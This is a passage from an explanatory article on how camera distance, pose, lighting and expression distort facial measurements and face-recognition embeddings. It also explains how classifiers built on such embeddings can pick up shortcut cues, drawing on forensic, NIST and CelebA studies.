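The focal length f cancels out of the ratios, so zooming in or cropping the picture afterwards doesn't change them. Only the distance between camera and face matters. A longer lens helps only because the photographer has to stand further back to fit the face in the frame. Real lenses can also bend the image, particularly near its edges.

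The camera would have to be about 6 metres away to keep the cheekbone error below 1%. Richard Vorder Bruegge of the FBI showed forensic scientists how to calculate the distance needed for an orthographic image of the face from nose to ears, in which depth no longer affects size, in his 2011 talk *Camera-to-Subject Distance and Facial Comparison Examinations*. The problem also arises when investigators lay a picture of a skull over a photograph of a missing person. Healy and Stephan (2023), in *Perspective distortion tolerances and skull‑face registration in craniofacial superimposition*, explain that the task is relatively straightforward if the skull's photographer exactly reproduces the viewpoint of the original photograph.

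Camera distance can make an average face appear highly unusual when measured from a photo. Suppose the invented norm for cheekbones, an average of 2.14 with a standard deviation of 0.10, came from measurements taken directly on people's heads. The man's true ratio is exactly average, but his ratio in the selfie is 1.79, which gives him a z-score of −3.5. If the ratios follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 4,000 would have a ratio that low.

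Camera distance can also produce a successful classifier from groups with identical true ratios. Suppose a researcher photographs 1,000 extraverts at 300 millimetres and 1,000 introverts at 1,500 millimetres, and the true ratios in both groups are spread around 2.14, as in the norm. The classifier uses a single rule, that a person with a smaller measured cheekbone ratio is more likely to be an extravert. Its AUC would be about 0.98, or about 0.61 if the distances were 1 metre and 1.5 metres. The rule uses no neural network or background pixels, and it would work even if every landmark were perfectly accurate.

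A real collection would mix many distances within each group, so the effect would usually be smaller. It disappears only if the distances are similar in both groups or the researcher corrects for them. Correcting a picture requires knowing the camera distance and the depth of each landmark, and an ordinary photograph doesn't show either directly.

### Turned heads, tilted heads and smiles

Alignment corrects for a head that tilts sideways, but not for one that turns to the side or nods, because turning and nodding move some parts of the face closer to the camera and others farther away.

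A sideways turn makes widths look narrower. With a distant camera, a turn of 20 degrees makes a pupil distance of 63 millimetres look like 59, so the ratio of any vertical distance to it comes out about 6% too large. Krista Kleinberg measured such effects at the University of Glasgow in *Facial anthropometry as an evidential tool in forensic image comparison* (2008). She photographed five volunteers at 10-degree intervals from the front to each side, and marked the outer eye corners, the top of the nose between the eyes and the middle of the mouth. Proportions that combined a horizontal line with a line to the mouth changed most. The changes were similar in all five people, which suggests that software could partly correct them if the angle were known.

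Nodding changes vertical distances. Suppose the base of the man's nose is 45 millimetres below his pupils and 20 millimetres in front of them. When he lowers his chin by an angle φ, a distant camera records a vertical distance of

45 cos φ + 20 sin φ

When he raises his chin, the plus becomes a minus. At 15 degrees, the distance is 48.6 millimetres with his chin down and 38.3 with it up. Cheekbone width divided by this distance is 3.0 when his head is level, 2.8 when he looks down and 3.5 when he looks up. Looking up therefore makes his face seem wider relative to its height.

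Holding the camera above a level face shifts the landmarks in almost the same way as lowering the chin. The same shift can therefore be a presentation cue, if people in one group tend to lower their chins, or an acquisition cue, if their photographers tend to hold the camera higher. Landmark positions alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

Head position also affected early systems that used more than measured distances. In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, Gross, Shi and Cohn tested two leading systems of the time on photographs taken from many directions. When the reference photographs were frontal, accuracy began to fall once the head was turned about 15 degrees and became unacceptable beyond about 30.

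Expressions affected the two systems less. FaceIt, a commercial product, recognised 96% of smiling people from a reference image with a neutral expression, but only 78% of people pretending to scream. Gross and colleagues suggest that most expressions mainly change the lower part of the face and leave enough information in the upper part to recognise someone. That doesn't help when measuring the mouth itself. If the corners of the man's mouth are 50 millimetres apart at rest and 60 when he smiles, his mouth ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.95.

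Procrustes alignment can make a smile change the measured positions of landmarks away from the mouth. Suppose the only landmarks are the two pupils and the two mouth corners, with the mouth 65 millimetres below the eyes, and the man's neutral face is the reference. His smile makes the whole set of points larger, so the alignment shrinks it by 3.7% to improve the overall fit.

| Distance | Neutral | Smiling, before alignment | Smiling, after alignment |
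|---|---|---|---|
| Between the pupils | 63.0 mm | 63.0 mm | 60.6 mm |
| Between the mouth corners | 50.0 mm | 60.0 mm | 57.8 mm |
| From the eyes down to the mouth | 65.0 mm | 65.0 mm | 62.6 mm |

His eyes now seem closer together, although they haven't moved. With 68 landmarks the effect is usually smaller, because many of the points stay where they were. But if one group smiles more than the other, a Procrustes analysis can still show a small difference in eye spacing caused by the movement of their mouths.

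### Measurements as evidence in court

Forensic examiners have used facial measurements to judge whether a suspect is the person in a surveillance video, a method called photo-anthropometry. It has all the problems above, because surveillance footage and police photographs are rarely taken with the same lens or from the same distance and angle.

Kleinberg, Vanezis and Burton (2007), in *Failure of anthropometry as a facial identification technique using high-quality photographs*, tested whether facial measurements could identify people under better conditions than most investigations offer. They used line-ups from earlier psychological research, each with one image from a video and ten photographs. All the images were high quality, but the video and the photographs came from different cameras. The researchers compared proportions and angles between four landmarks: the outer corners of the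 eyes, the top of the nose and the middle of the mouth. These measurements did not identify people accurately, and no landmark worked better than the others.

The failure with four landmarks doesn't show that a larger set would do as badly. In her thesis, Kleinberg used 37 landmarks and 59 proportions to compare 80 video images with 119 photographs. Her best method converted the proportions to z-scores and compared their overall pattern. In about three-quarters of the cases tested, it narrowed the database to five photographs for a person to check. This could save an investigator time, but she concluded that the results were not good enough to use as evidence in court.

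She also estimated that differences in how people take photographs and place landmarks make a proportion uncertain by about 5%. For a cheekbone ratio of 2.14, that is 0.11, roughly the standard deviation between people in the invented norm. Measurements this uncertain can rule out very different faces, but they can't tell apart many people with similar proportions.

In the United States, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) has proposed a *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), which says that photo-anthropometry "shall not be used" to compare faces for intelligence, access control, investigations or court testimony. The guide permits other uses, such as research. OSAC cites the 2007 experiment and a 2011 study by Reuben Moreton and Johanna Morley as evidence that the method gives inconsistent results and may mislead. The guide adds that examiners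 should know the focal length, lens distortion and camera distance of both pictures, and that measurements are suitable only when the conditions are controlled and the same. It is a proposal for a standards body to consider, and ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison* has the same title and purpose.

The recommended alternative is morphological analysis, in which a trained examiner compares two faces feature by feature, including the ears, nostrils and any scars. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which develops guidance for such examiners, also advises this method, according to Encyclopedia.pub. OSAC still includes relative proportions among the things to compare, and warns that angle and lighting affect the analysis. When Kleinberg applied this method by describing each face separately with a checklist of 20 features, only 2.5% of the comparisons gave a correct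 match with no false ones. She suggested comparing the pictures side by side instead.

These findings concern identifying one person. A measurement too uncertain for that can still distinguish two large groups, because random errors average out over many photographs. The effect of a consistent difference in camera distance does not average out. Photographing one group at 1 metre and the other at 1.5 metres shifts one group's cheekbone ratio by 1.9% relative to the other's. Matching camera conditions is therefore as important when predicting a trait such as sexual orientation from landmark distances as when identifying a suspect.

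## How current face recognition matches a face to a stored reference

Current systems recognise people by comparing embeddings, rather than measured distances as Kanade's program did. They use a few landmarks only to align the picture beforehand. Embeddings also contain some information about head angle, lighting and image source, which a second classifier can use.

### Where the "80 nodal points" come from

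Many popular explanations still describe face recognition as measuring the face. According to CGTN's *The ways facial recognition technology is used in China* (2019), an adult's face has roughly 80 permanent "nodal points", which combine into a facial signature. A South China Morning Post graphic gives a similar account, with more than 80 points, and names the explainer website howstuffworks.com beside it.

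The HowStuffWorks page on that website describes one old product, FaceIt, the commercial program that Gross and colleagues tested on smiling and screaming faces. According to the page, FaceIt measured about 80 nodal points and turned them into a numerical code called a faceprint. The page lists only five of the 80, and all five are distances or shapes rather than points. One is the depth of the eye sockets, which nobody can measure directly from a single frontal photograph.

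The account is doubtful even for FaceIt. Joseph Atick of Visionics, which sold the program before Identix did, said in SPIE's *'Facing' potential threats with algorithms* that it scanned whole regions of the face instead of looking for separate points, because bad light makes landmarks hard to find. HowStuffWorks reports that FaceIt compared faces in three passes, using a small "vector" template for a fast search, then a template of local features, then one of skin texture. Identix (2005) defined a template only as "a mathematical representation of a biometric sample". Measured distances may have contributed to the vector template, but skin texture is not a distance between points.

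The iPhone may add to the confusion, because it shines a grid of 30,000 infrared dots on the face to build a crude three-dimensional model, as the South China Morning Post also explains. The dots fall wherever the projector points, so they don't mark eye corners or any other defined part of the face.

### From photograph to embedding

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2026) credits the DeepFace system with showing that alignment and a deep network work well together on a large scale. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of this method that researchers still use.

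Suppose the employer of the man on the building site wants to check his identity. A detector draws a box around his face, and landmark software finds five points: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

The system then fits these points to a template, a fixed set of positions in a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Suppose the template puts the eyes at (38, 52) and (74, 52), the tip of the nose at (56, 72) and the mouth corners at (42, 92) and (71, 92). Procrustes alignment finds the shift, rotation and scale that best fit the man's points to the template, and the system applies them to the whole picture. His pupils are 70 pixels apart in the photograph and should be 36 apart in the crop, so the picture shrinks to about half its width and height.

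A recognition system discards the aligned landmark coordinates and passes only the pixels of the crop to the network, whereas researchers doing a Procrustes analysis study the coordinates themselves. A slightly misplaced landmark therefore moves or resizes the crop a little, but it doesn't enter the comparison as a wrong measurement.

The crop contains more than the face. If the 36 pixels between the man's pupils represent 63 millimetres, the crop's 112-pixel width represents 196 millimetres. His cheekbones are 135 millimetres wide, which leaves about 30 millimetres on each side for ears, hair and scaffolding. The top edge is about 90 millimetres above his eyes, so the crop also includes much of his cap.

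In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the network passes the crop through 50 or 100 layers of calculations. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later ones combine them into larger patterns. The output is a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Developers do not assign a meaning to any of these numbers, so none of them stands for the width of the nose, for example.

To compare the new embedding a with a stored embedding b, the system usually calculates their cosine similarity:

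cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. The employer's record of the man is (2, 1, 2), and the new photograph gives (1, 2, 2). Both arrows have length 3, so the similarity is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89. A stranger with the embedding (2, −2, 1) would get (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44. With a match threshold of 0.6, the system would accept the man and reject the stranger.

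Some systems compare distances instead. *FaceNet* (2015) introduced an embedding of 128 numbers and treated two photographs as a match when the distance between their embeddings was small enough. If the embeddings are drawn as arrows of length 1, the squared distance between their tips is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows, so comparing distances ranks pairs of photographs in the same order as comparing angles.

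A system with several photographs of a person can average the photographs' embeddings to make the stored reference, as Deng and colleagues did. Averaging reduces the effect of lighting only if the lighting varies between the photographs.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. The ArcFace loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ e^(s cos(θ_yᵢ + m)) / ( e^(s cos(θ_yᵢ + m)) + Σ_{j≠yᵢ} e^(s cos θⱼ) ) ]

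The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of training photographs in the current batch, and i numbers them.
- yᵢ is the person in photograph i, and j runs over all the other people in the training collection.
- θⱼ is the angle between the embedding of photograph i and the centre for person j. A centre is a list of 512 numbers that the network learns for each person during training.
- θ_yᵢ is the angle between the embedding and the centre for the correct person.
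- m is the margin, an extra angle that makes the correct match look worse than it is. Deng and colleagues chose 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.
- s is a scale factor, set to 64, which makes the loss respond strongly to small differences between the cosines.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and log is the natural logarithm.

The fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero when the embedding is much nearer to the correct centre than to any other, even after the program adds the margin.

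Suppose there are only two people, and an embedding is 40 degrees from the correct centre and 65 degrees from the other. Without the margin, the loss would be practically zero and training would barely move the embedding. With the margin, the correct angle is counted as about 69 degrees, so the loss rises to about 3.8 and training pulls the embedding towards its centre. If the embedding were 30 degrees from the correct centre and still 65 degrees from the other, the loss with the margin would be only about 0.002.

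The loss rewards embeddings that put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. It contains no term for lighting, head angle or background, so training reduces their influence only as far as they make it harder to tell people apart.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the margin by training the same network with and without it. On the training photographs, the margin reduced the average angle between an embedding and that person's mean embedding from 50.5 to 38.5 degrees. It increased the average angle between one person's mean embedding and the nearest other person's from 59.2 to 65.8 degrees. On LFW ("Labeled Faces in the Wild"), a test collection of 5,749 other people, the margin mostly brought photographs of the same person closer together. The average angle to a person's own mean fell from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees, while the average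 angle between nearest means rose by only one degree.

The centres are needed only during training. Developers then discard them and keep the network, which can compute an embedding for someone who was not in the collection. An employer can therefore add a new worker by storing one embedding, without retraining the network.

Researchers have since changed the margin and enlarged the training collections more than they have changed the principle. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, in *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, used AdaFace, which adjusts the margin to the quality of each picture, alongside a loss that they call ArcFace with a combined margin. The combined formula replaces cos(θ + m) with

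cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃

With their settings (m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0 and m₃ = 0.4), the program subtracts 0.4 from the cosine and adds nothing to the angle. This is the rule used by CosFace, a slightly older method, so the name "ArcFace" in a paper doesn't always mean the original formula. The combined margin and AdaFace performed almost equally well in their tests, with average accuracies of 97.43% and 97.32% over five collections.

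Training datasets have grown. Deng and colleagues trained their best-known model on 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people. Glint360k, a newer dataset, has 17.1 million pictures of 360,000 people.

### False matches and false non-matches

NIST defines two error rates for a match threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that score below it.

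Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. In an invented example, a threshold of 0.3 might accept one pair of strangers in 10,000 and reject 0.1% of genuine pairs, while 0.4 might accept one in a million and reject 0.5%. A false non-match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false match rate at the same threshold.

A rate of one false match per million comparisons sounds strict, but it is too loose for a large search. Suppose the police compare a photograph with the records of ten million people who are not in it. The expected number of false matches is

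10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the man in the photograph is in the database, his record will probably be one of about eleven the search returns, and a person or another test has to pick it out.

For searches, NIST uses the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one wrong person. Keeping this rate at 0.3% with ten million records would require a false match rate of about three in ten billion, assuming the search makes ten million separate comparisons with the same error rate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms work differently, so only a search test can measure their errors.

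The false match rate also depends on who is in the database. Two men of the same age and ancestry are more likely to produce a false match than a young woman and an old man. NIST therefore advises estimating the rate from pairs of people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. It also finds that the rate at a single threshold varies between such groups, even with good photographs. One possible cause it gives is too few training pictures of a group. Ten false matches are therefore expected only if the average rate for the database is one in a million.

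### NIST's results in 2026

NIST tests verification algorithms from hundreds of developers on several kinds of official photograph. The table gives results from October 2026, compiled in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) by Neurotechnology, which competes in the test. The median is the middle result among developers with a score for that kind of photograph.

| Pictures compared | False match rate at the threshold | Lowest false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
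|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

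Four developers, Paravision, Innovatrics, QazSmartVision.AI and TrueSight Laboratories, share the best mugshot result, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. Twelve more are 0.01 percentage points behind, a difference of 100 errors in a million genuine comparisons.

Photo conditions matter far more than such gaps. Mugshots are well-lit frontal portraits that average 113 pixels between the eyes. Border photos average 38 pixels, and officers take them with webcams, often at close range and sometimes against strong light. At a kiosk, nobody supervises the traveller, who often looks down or stands partly outside the frame. The lowest error with kiosk photos is about 12 times the lowest with two border photos, even though the threshold for the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches.

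Some of the difference between the rows may come from who was photographed. The mugshots show only adults in the United States, while the border photos show travellers from more than 100 countries, including children as young as 12. The row for large differences in head angle is more informative because it comes from the same two collections as the row above it. Its median error is about five times as high as in that row, but its lowest error is less than twice as high. The best developers have therefore solved much more of the head-angle problem than the typical developer has.

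Miss rates in searches also vary with the type of photo. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that an Idemia algorithm failed to find 0.13% of people when it compared visa and border photos, at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. It missed 4.74% with visa and kiosk photos, and 7.50% when it searched for people photographed in profile among frontal mugshots.

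NIST also describes how photography can cause error rates to differ between groups of people. Underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin increases false non-matches. So does failing to adjust the camera for height, because it then photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above. These errors come from how the photo was taken, but they look like a property of the group.

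### Head angle, lighting and image source in the embedding

A system that recognises a man in both sun and shade may still keep information about the light in his embedding. Researchers have tested this by training a simple classifier, given only the embeddings, to predict how the pictures were taken.

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) ran 24,502 pictures of 500 people through two recognition networks. They trained linear classifiers on 18,000 of the pictures and tested them on the rest. Each classifier calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a picture's embedding.

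| What the classifier predicted | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| How far the head was turned sideways | Within 8.1 degrees | Within 8.6 degrees |
| Whether the head was level, or tilted up or down by more than 8 degrees | 77.0% correct | 71.5% correct |
| Whether the picture was a still photograph or a video frame | 87.1% correct | 93.3% correct |

The result for up-and-down tilt is weaker than it looks, because most of the heads were level and a classifier could do well by always guessing "level". The result for image source has a different problem, because Parde and colleagues divided the pictures at random and the same person could appear in both the training and the test pictures. If most of one politician's pictures were video frames, recognising the politician would help a classifier guess the source.

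Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, used laser scans of 140 heads to make pictures in which a person's identity did not predict the lighting. A computer rendered each head from five directions, from frontal to 60 degrees, once under a spotlight and once under even light from all around. Every person therefore appeared in every condition across the 1,400 pictures.

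The recognition network had been trained on 5.7 million ordinary photographs of 58,020 people, and it separated the 140 heads almost perfectly. A linear classifier could still identify from the embeddings which light had been on the head in 95.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It estimated the head angle with an average error of 6.3 degrees. Always guessing 30 degrees would give an average error of 17.

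Hill and colleagues also mapped the embeddings to see which were close together, and found that pictures of each person formed a cluster. Within each cluster, pictures under the spotlight were separate from those under even light, and both groups were ordered by head angle. The network had therefore kept information about the lighting, but a change of light moved an embedding much less than a change of person did.

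The two lights in this experiment were very different, so the 95.2% doesn't show how well a classifier could detect a small difference in lighting between two rooms. The networks are also several years old. However, the result fits what the training rewards, and a separate group of researchers found a similar pattern in another network. *Reconstruction-Based Disentanglement for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (2017) reports a substantial correlation between head angle and the embeddings of VGGFace, a network trained on 2.6 million pictures. To address this, it proposes training a network with labels for both head angle and identity, and separating its output into identity and non-identity parts.

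### Colour, hair and beards

Colour contributes very little to recognition. Bhatta and colleagues trained some networks on colour pictures and others on grey copies of them, then tested all the networks on colour pictures. Training on grey copies reduced average accuracy by only 0.04 to 0.20 percentage points. They also compared similarity scores for pairs of colour pictures with scores for grey copies of the same pairs, and found a correlation of about 0.97.

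The researchers suspected that the networks gained almost nothing from colour because of the collections they were trained on. In three popular collections, between 34% and 60% of the people have at least one grey picture, which a network that relied on colour would have trouble matching to the person's other pictures. But when the researchers removed the grey pictures from one collection and trained again, the networks still gained almost nothing from colour.

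A suntan or a shadow could still have an effect despite this finding, because both darken parts of the face, and a grey copy removes hue but keeps brightness. The experiment also measured recognition accuracy, not whether someone could predict colour from the embeddings, and a network can encode a signal that contributes almost nothing to its accuracy.

Hair and beards change the pixels in the crop much more than a change of hue does. A beard hides the jaw and adds texture. If a man shaves between two photographs, their similarity can fall, causing a false non-match. Two different men with full beards have less visible skin to distinguish them and share a large dark area, which can cause a false match. Long hair across the face can cause both errors. HowStuffWorks lists it among the things that hindered FaceIt, although the program could supposedly compensate for a new beard or moustache.

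Training on varied pictures should reduce these effects, but only if each person's appearance changes between pictures. If a celebrity has the same beard in every picture, the beard is a reliable way to recognise him, and the network can lower its ArcFace loss by using it. The singer Bono may be an example. Parde and colleagues found that his embeddings differed little between frontal and profile pictures, and suggested that this could be because his tinted sunglasses are easy to detect from any direction.

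A researcher could measure the effect of a beard by photographing men before and after shaving on the same day, with the same camera and lighting. Comparing bearded men with clean-shaven men would be less informative because the groups may also differ in age and ancestry.

### How lighting passes to a second classifier

The recognition system and a classifier built on its output use the same numbers in different ways. Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two depend on the person, and the third is +1 in sunlight and −1 indoors.

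| Picture | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Ahmed in sunlight | (10, 0, 1) |
| Ahmed indoors | (10, 0, −1) |
| Ben in sunlight | (0, 10, 1) |
| Ben indoors | (0, 10, −1) |

The cosine similarity between Ahmed's two pictures is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. Between Ahmed and Ben, it is 0.01 if the light is the same and −0.01 if it is different. With any threshold between 0.01 and 0.98, the system makes no errors, and the lighting does not affect which pictures it matches.

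Further training would hardly change this. If the centres for Ahmed and Ben are at (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), each picture is about 6 degrees from the correct centre and 90 degrees from the other. That easily satisfies the ArcFace margin, so the loss is practically zero, and removing the third number would barely reduce it.

Suppose a researcher uses these embeddings to distinguish extraverts from introverts, and most of the extraverts' pictures come from outdoor festivals. A logistic regression can give the first two numbers a weight of zero and the third a large positive weight, so its score depends only on the lighting. If all the extraverts were in the sun and all the introverts indoors, the AUC would be 1.

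Cosine similarity combines the numbers by a fixed rule, so a small one has little influence on the result. Logistic regression can multiply that number by a hundred if that helps predict the label. In a real embedding, information about lighting is usually spread over many of the 512 numbers, but a weighted sum can still recover it, as Hill and colleagues' classifier did.

The same applies to head angle, image source and any other signal that remains in the embedding. Several studies of sexual orientation and political views put a simple classifier on top of a face recognition network. The network's success at recognising people in different conditions doesn't show that the classifier uses only the face. A researcher can check for a particular signal by training another classifier on the same embeddings to predict, for example, whether a picture was taken outdoors. If it succeeds and the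 labelled groups differ in how often they were photographed outdoors, lighting is a possible explanation for the original result. Even if this classifier fails, a more flexible one might find the signal.

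## How a classifier comes to use the wrong cue: gender and hair colour

A face embedding can carry information about lighting and head angle as well as identity, so a classifier built on it has several possible cues. Training favours the cues that best separate the labelled groups, whether or not the researcher intended them.

### What the loss measures

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

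L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of training photographs, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label for photograph i. If the classifier gives an extravert a 90% probability of being an extravert, that photograph adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 10% it adds 2.30.

The formula does not depend on how the classifier arrived at the probability. A correct answer based on the sunlight lowers the loss as much as one based on the jaw. The better a cue separates the labels, the more it therefore lowers the loss.

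Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in rats, which one of them heard about from another researcher. The rats seemed to distinguish maze walls of slightly different colours, although rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large and varied training datasets contain systematic biases.

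### A weak facial cue and a strong lighting cue

Suppose a researcher has photographs of introverts and extraverts, with two numbers for each photograph, one for a facial feature and one for the brightness of the light. Within each group, the two numbers are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Extraverts average 0.5 higher than introverts on the facial feature. They average 1.5 higher on brightness, because more of their pictures come from outdoor events.

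When the averages of two such bell curves differ by d, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The facial cue alone gives an AUC of 0.64, and the lighting cue alone gives 0.86.

To combine them, set the zero of each cue midway between the two groups' averages. A value of x is then e^(dx) times as common among extraverts as among introverts. Because the cues are independent, these ratios multiply, and with equally large groups the logarithm of the odds that someone is an extravert is

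0.5 × facial cue + 1.5 × lighting cue

This formula also gives the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, so a logistic regression with enough training photographs will come very close to it. The formula weights lighting three times as heavily as the face. For an extravert with a facial score of 1, photographed in dim light with a lighting score of −1, it gives −1, or a 27% probability of being an extravert, even though the facial score alone would suggest extraversion.

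The next table shows what happens when the researcher applies the same formula to new photographs without retraining.

| New photographs | Lighting difference | AUC of the formula | AUC of the facial cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Same lighting for both groups | 0 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Introverts in the brighter light | −1.5 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

With the original lighting, adding the facial cue to the lighting cue raises the AUC by only 0.01. When both groups have the same lighting, brightness still varies from picture to picture, and the formula multiplies that variation by 1.5. This irrelevant variation hides most of the facial signal, so the formula does worse than the facial cue alone.

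A low score on new photographs therefore doesn't prove that faces contain no signal. In the second row, retraining the classifier on evenly lit pictures would give a score of 0.64.

A logistic regression uses both cues, but a neural network may largely ignore the weaker one. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks trained with cross-entropy tend to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) trained networks on pictures with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a different place for each class. Accuracy was almost perfect on test pictures with the square and much lower on pictures without it. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, lost the least accuracy, and vision transformers, a newer design, lost the most. Larger adjustments at each training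 step made the drop in accuracy bigger.

### A reversed cue in voice recordings

Researchers have produced the extreme case in the last row of the table in real systems. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, worked with software that distinguishes real speech from computer-generated speech. They altered the recordings of one class, for example by adding noise to all the fakes, and did this separately for the training and test recordings.

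The researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings the software rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the rates for a neural network and gives two figures where the researchers ran the test once for each class.

| Alteration | All recordings altered | Same class altered in training and test | Opposite class altered in the test |
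|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 4.05% | 0.22% and 0.01% | 99.82% and 99.95% |
| MP3 compression | 3.12% | 0.88% and 0.52% | 35.96% and 36.03% |
| Loudness adjustment | 2.98% | 2.20% and 1.32% | 7.79% and 9.88% |

Noise made the task almost trivial when it always accompanied the same class. When it accompanied the other class instead, the network misclassified nearly every recording.

A network can also make errors on unfamiliar recordings without having learned a shortcut, and the experiment's design separates the two effects. When the researchers added noise to every test recording but no training recordings, the error rate was 14.71%. The noise was new to the network but wasn't associated with either class, so it raised the error rate without reversing the answers.

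Sahidullah and colleagues also fitted a regression to the network's scores. Real recordings scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than fakes because of the speech itself. The association with noise raised this gap by 1.20, to 1.70, when it was the same as in training, and lowered it by 1.20, to −0.70, when it was reversed. For loudness, the shift was only about 0.02. Researchers could run a similar experiment with faces by brightening the photographs of one group, but they would first have to suspect that lighting mattered.

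### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the internet. Paid annotators gave each photograph 40 yes-or-no labels, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). The labels include blond hair, lipstick and "male". Most of the blond celebrities are women, so researchers often use the collection to study shortcuts in classifiers.

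The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not. The classifier is meant to use hair colour, but it can use gender as a shortcut. Face shape can therefore also be a wrong cue, if the classifier uses it to guess that someone is a woman and so probably blond.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, or 0.85%, show blond men. A standard network trained on all 162,770 classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 41.1% in the group where it did worst.

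Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because the group is so small. If blond men made up 0.85% of the test pictures as well, a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still be right 99.15% of the time.

The network was at least 99.9% accurate on the training pictures in every group. It had apparently memorised the blond men in those pictures without learning a rule that worked for other blond men.

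Incorrect labels could also lower the score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate. But a different training method scored 88.9% in the worst group with the same photographs and labels, so labelling errors can't explain most of the failures.

The 41.1% figure doesn't show which sign of gender the network used. It could have been face shape, hair length or make-up.

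### Lipstick as a sign of gender

Researchers have also trained classifiers on CelebA to predict gender, and lipstick is a possible shortcut there. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, developed a method for finding the parts of a face that influence such a classifier most:

1. For each photograph, an existing technique called Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the classifier's output.
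2. The method divides the picture into 19 regions, such as the upper lip, the hair, a necklace or the background.
3. It averages the heat in each region over all the photographs in which that region appears, then ranks the regions.

They applied it to two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset with a more even mix of genders and races. The table shows the ranks of five regions linked to the labels most closely associated with gender in CelebA.

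| Region | Trained on CelebA | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1st | 13th |
| Necklace | 3rd | 6th |
| Earrings | 6th | 4th |
| Skin | 7th | 7th |
| Hair | 18th | 16th |

The lips' fall from first to 13th fits the lipstick explanation but doesn't prove it. A heat map shows which pixels influence the classifier, but not which property of those pixels matters, so the shape of the lips or a smile could produce the same heat map. Comparing the classifier's errors on women with and without lipstick would test the explanation more directly.

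The method also works better for some cues than for others. Sarridis and colleagues ran experiments on CelebA photographs selected so that an attribute matched the label in 99% of cases. The lips ranked first when the attribute was lipstick and the label was gender, but the glasses ranked only sixth when the attribute was glasses. Either the classifier made little use of the glasses, or it did use them and the method failed to detect this. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent record of what the classifiers used.

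In another 12 experiments, two attributes, such as smiling and blond hair, both matched the label. Both corresponding regions ranked in the top three in only four of these experiments. This fits the idea that a network can rely on one good predictor without using another. Removing one shortcut may therefore lead a retrained network to use another.

### Gender from three colour values

In general photo collections, much cruder cues than lipstick can predict gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues studied COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday scenes. The gender labels for these images record how people appeared to annotators or caption writers, not how they described themselves.

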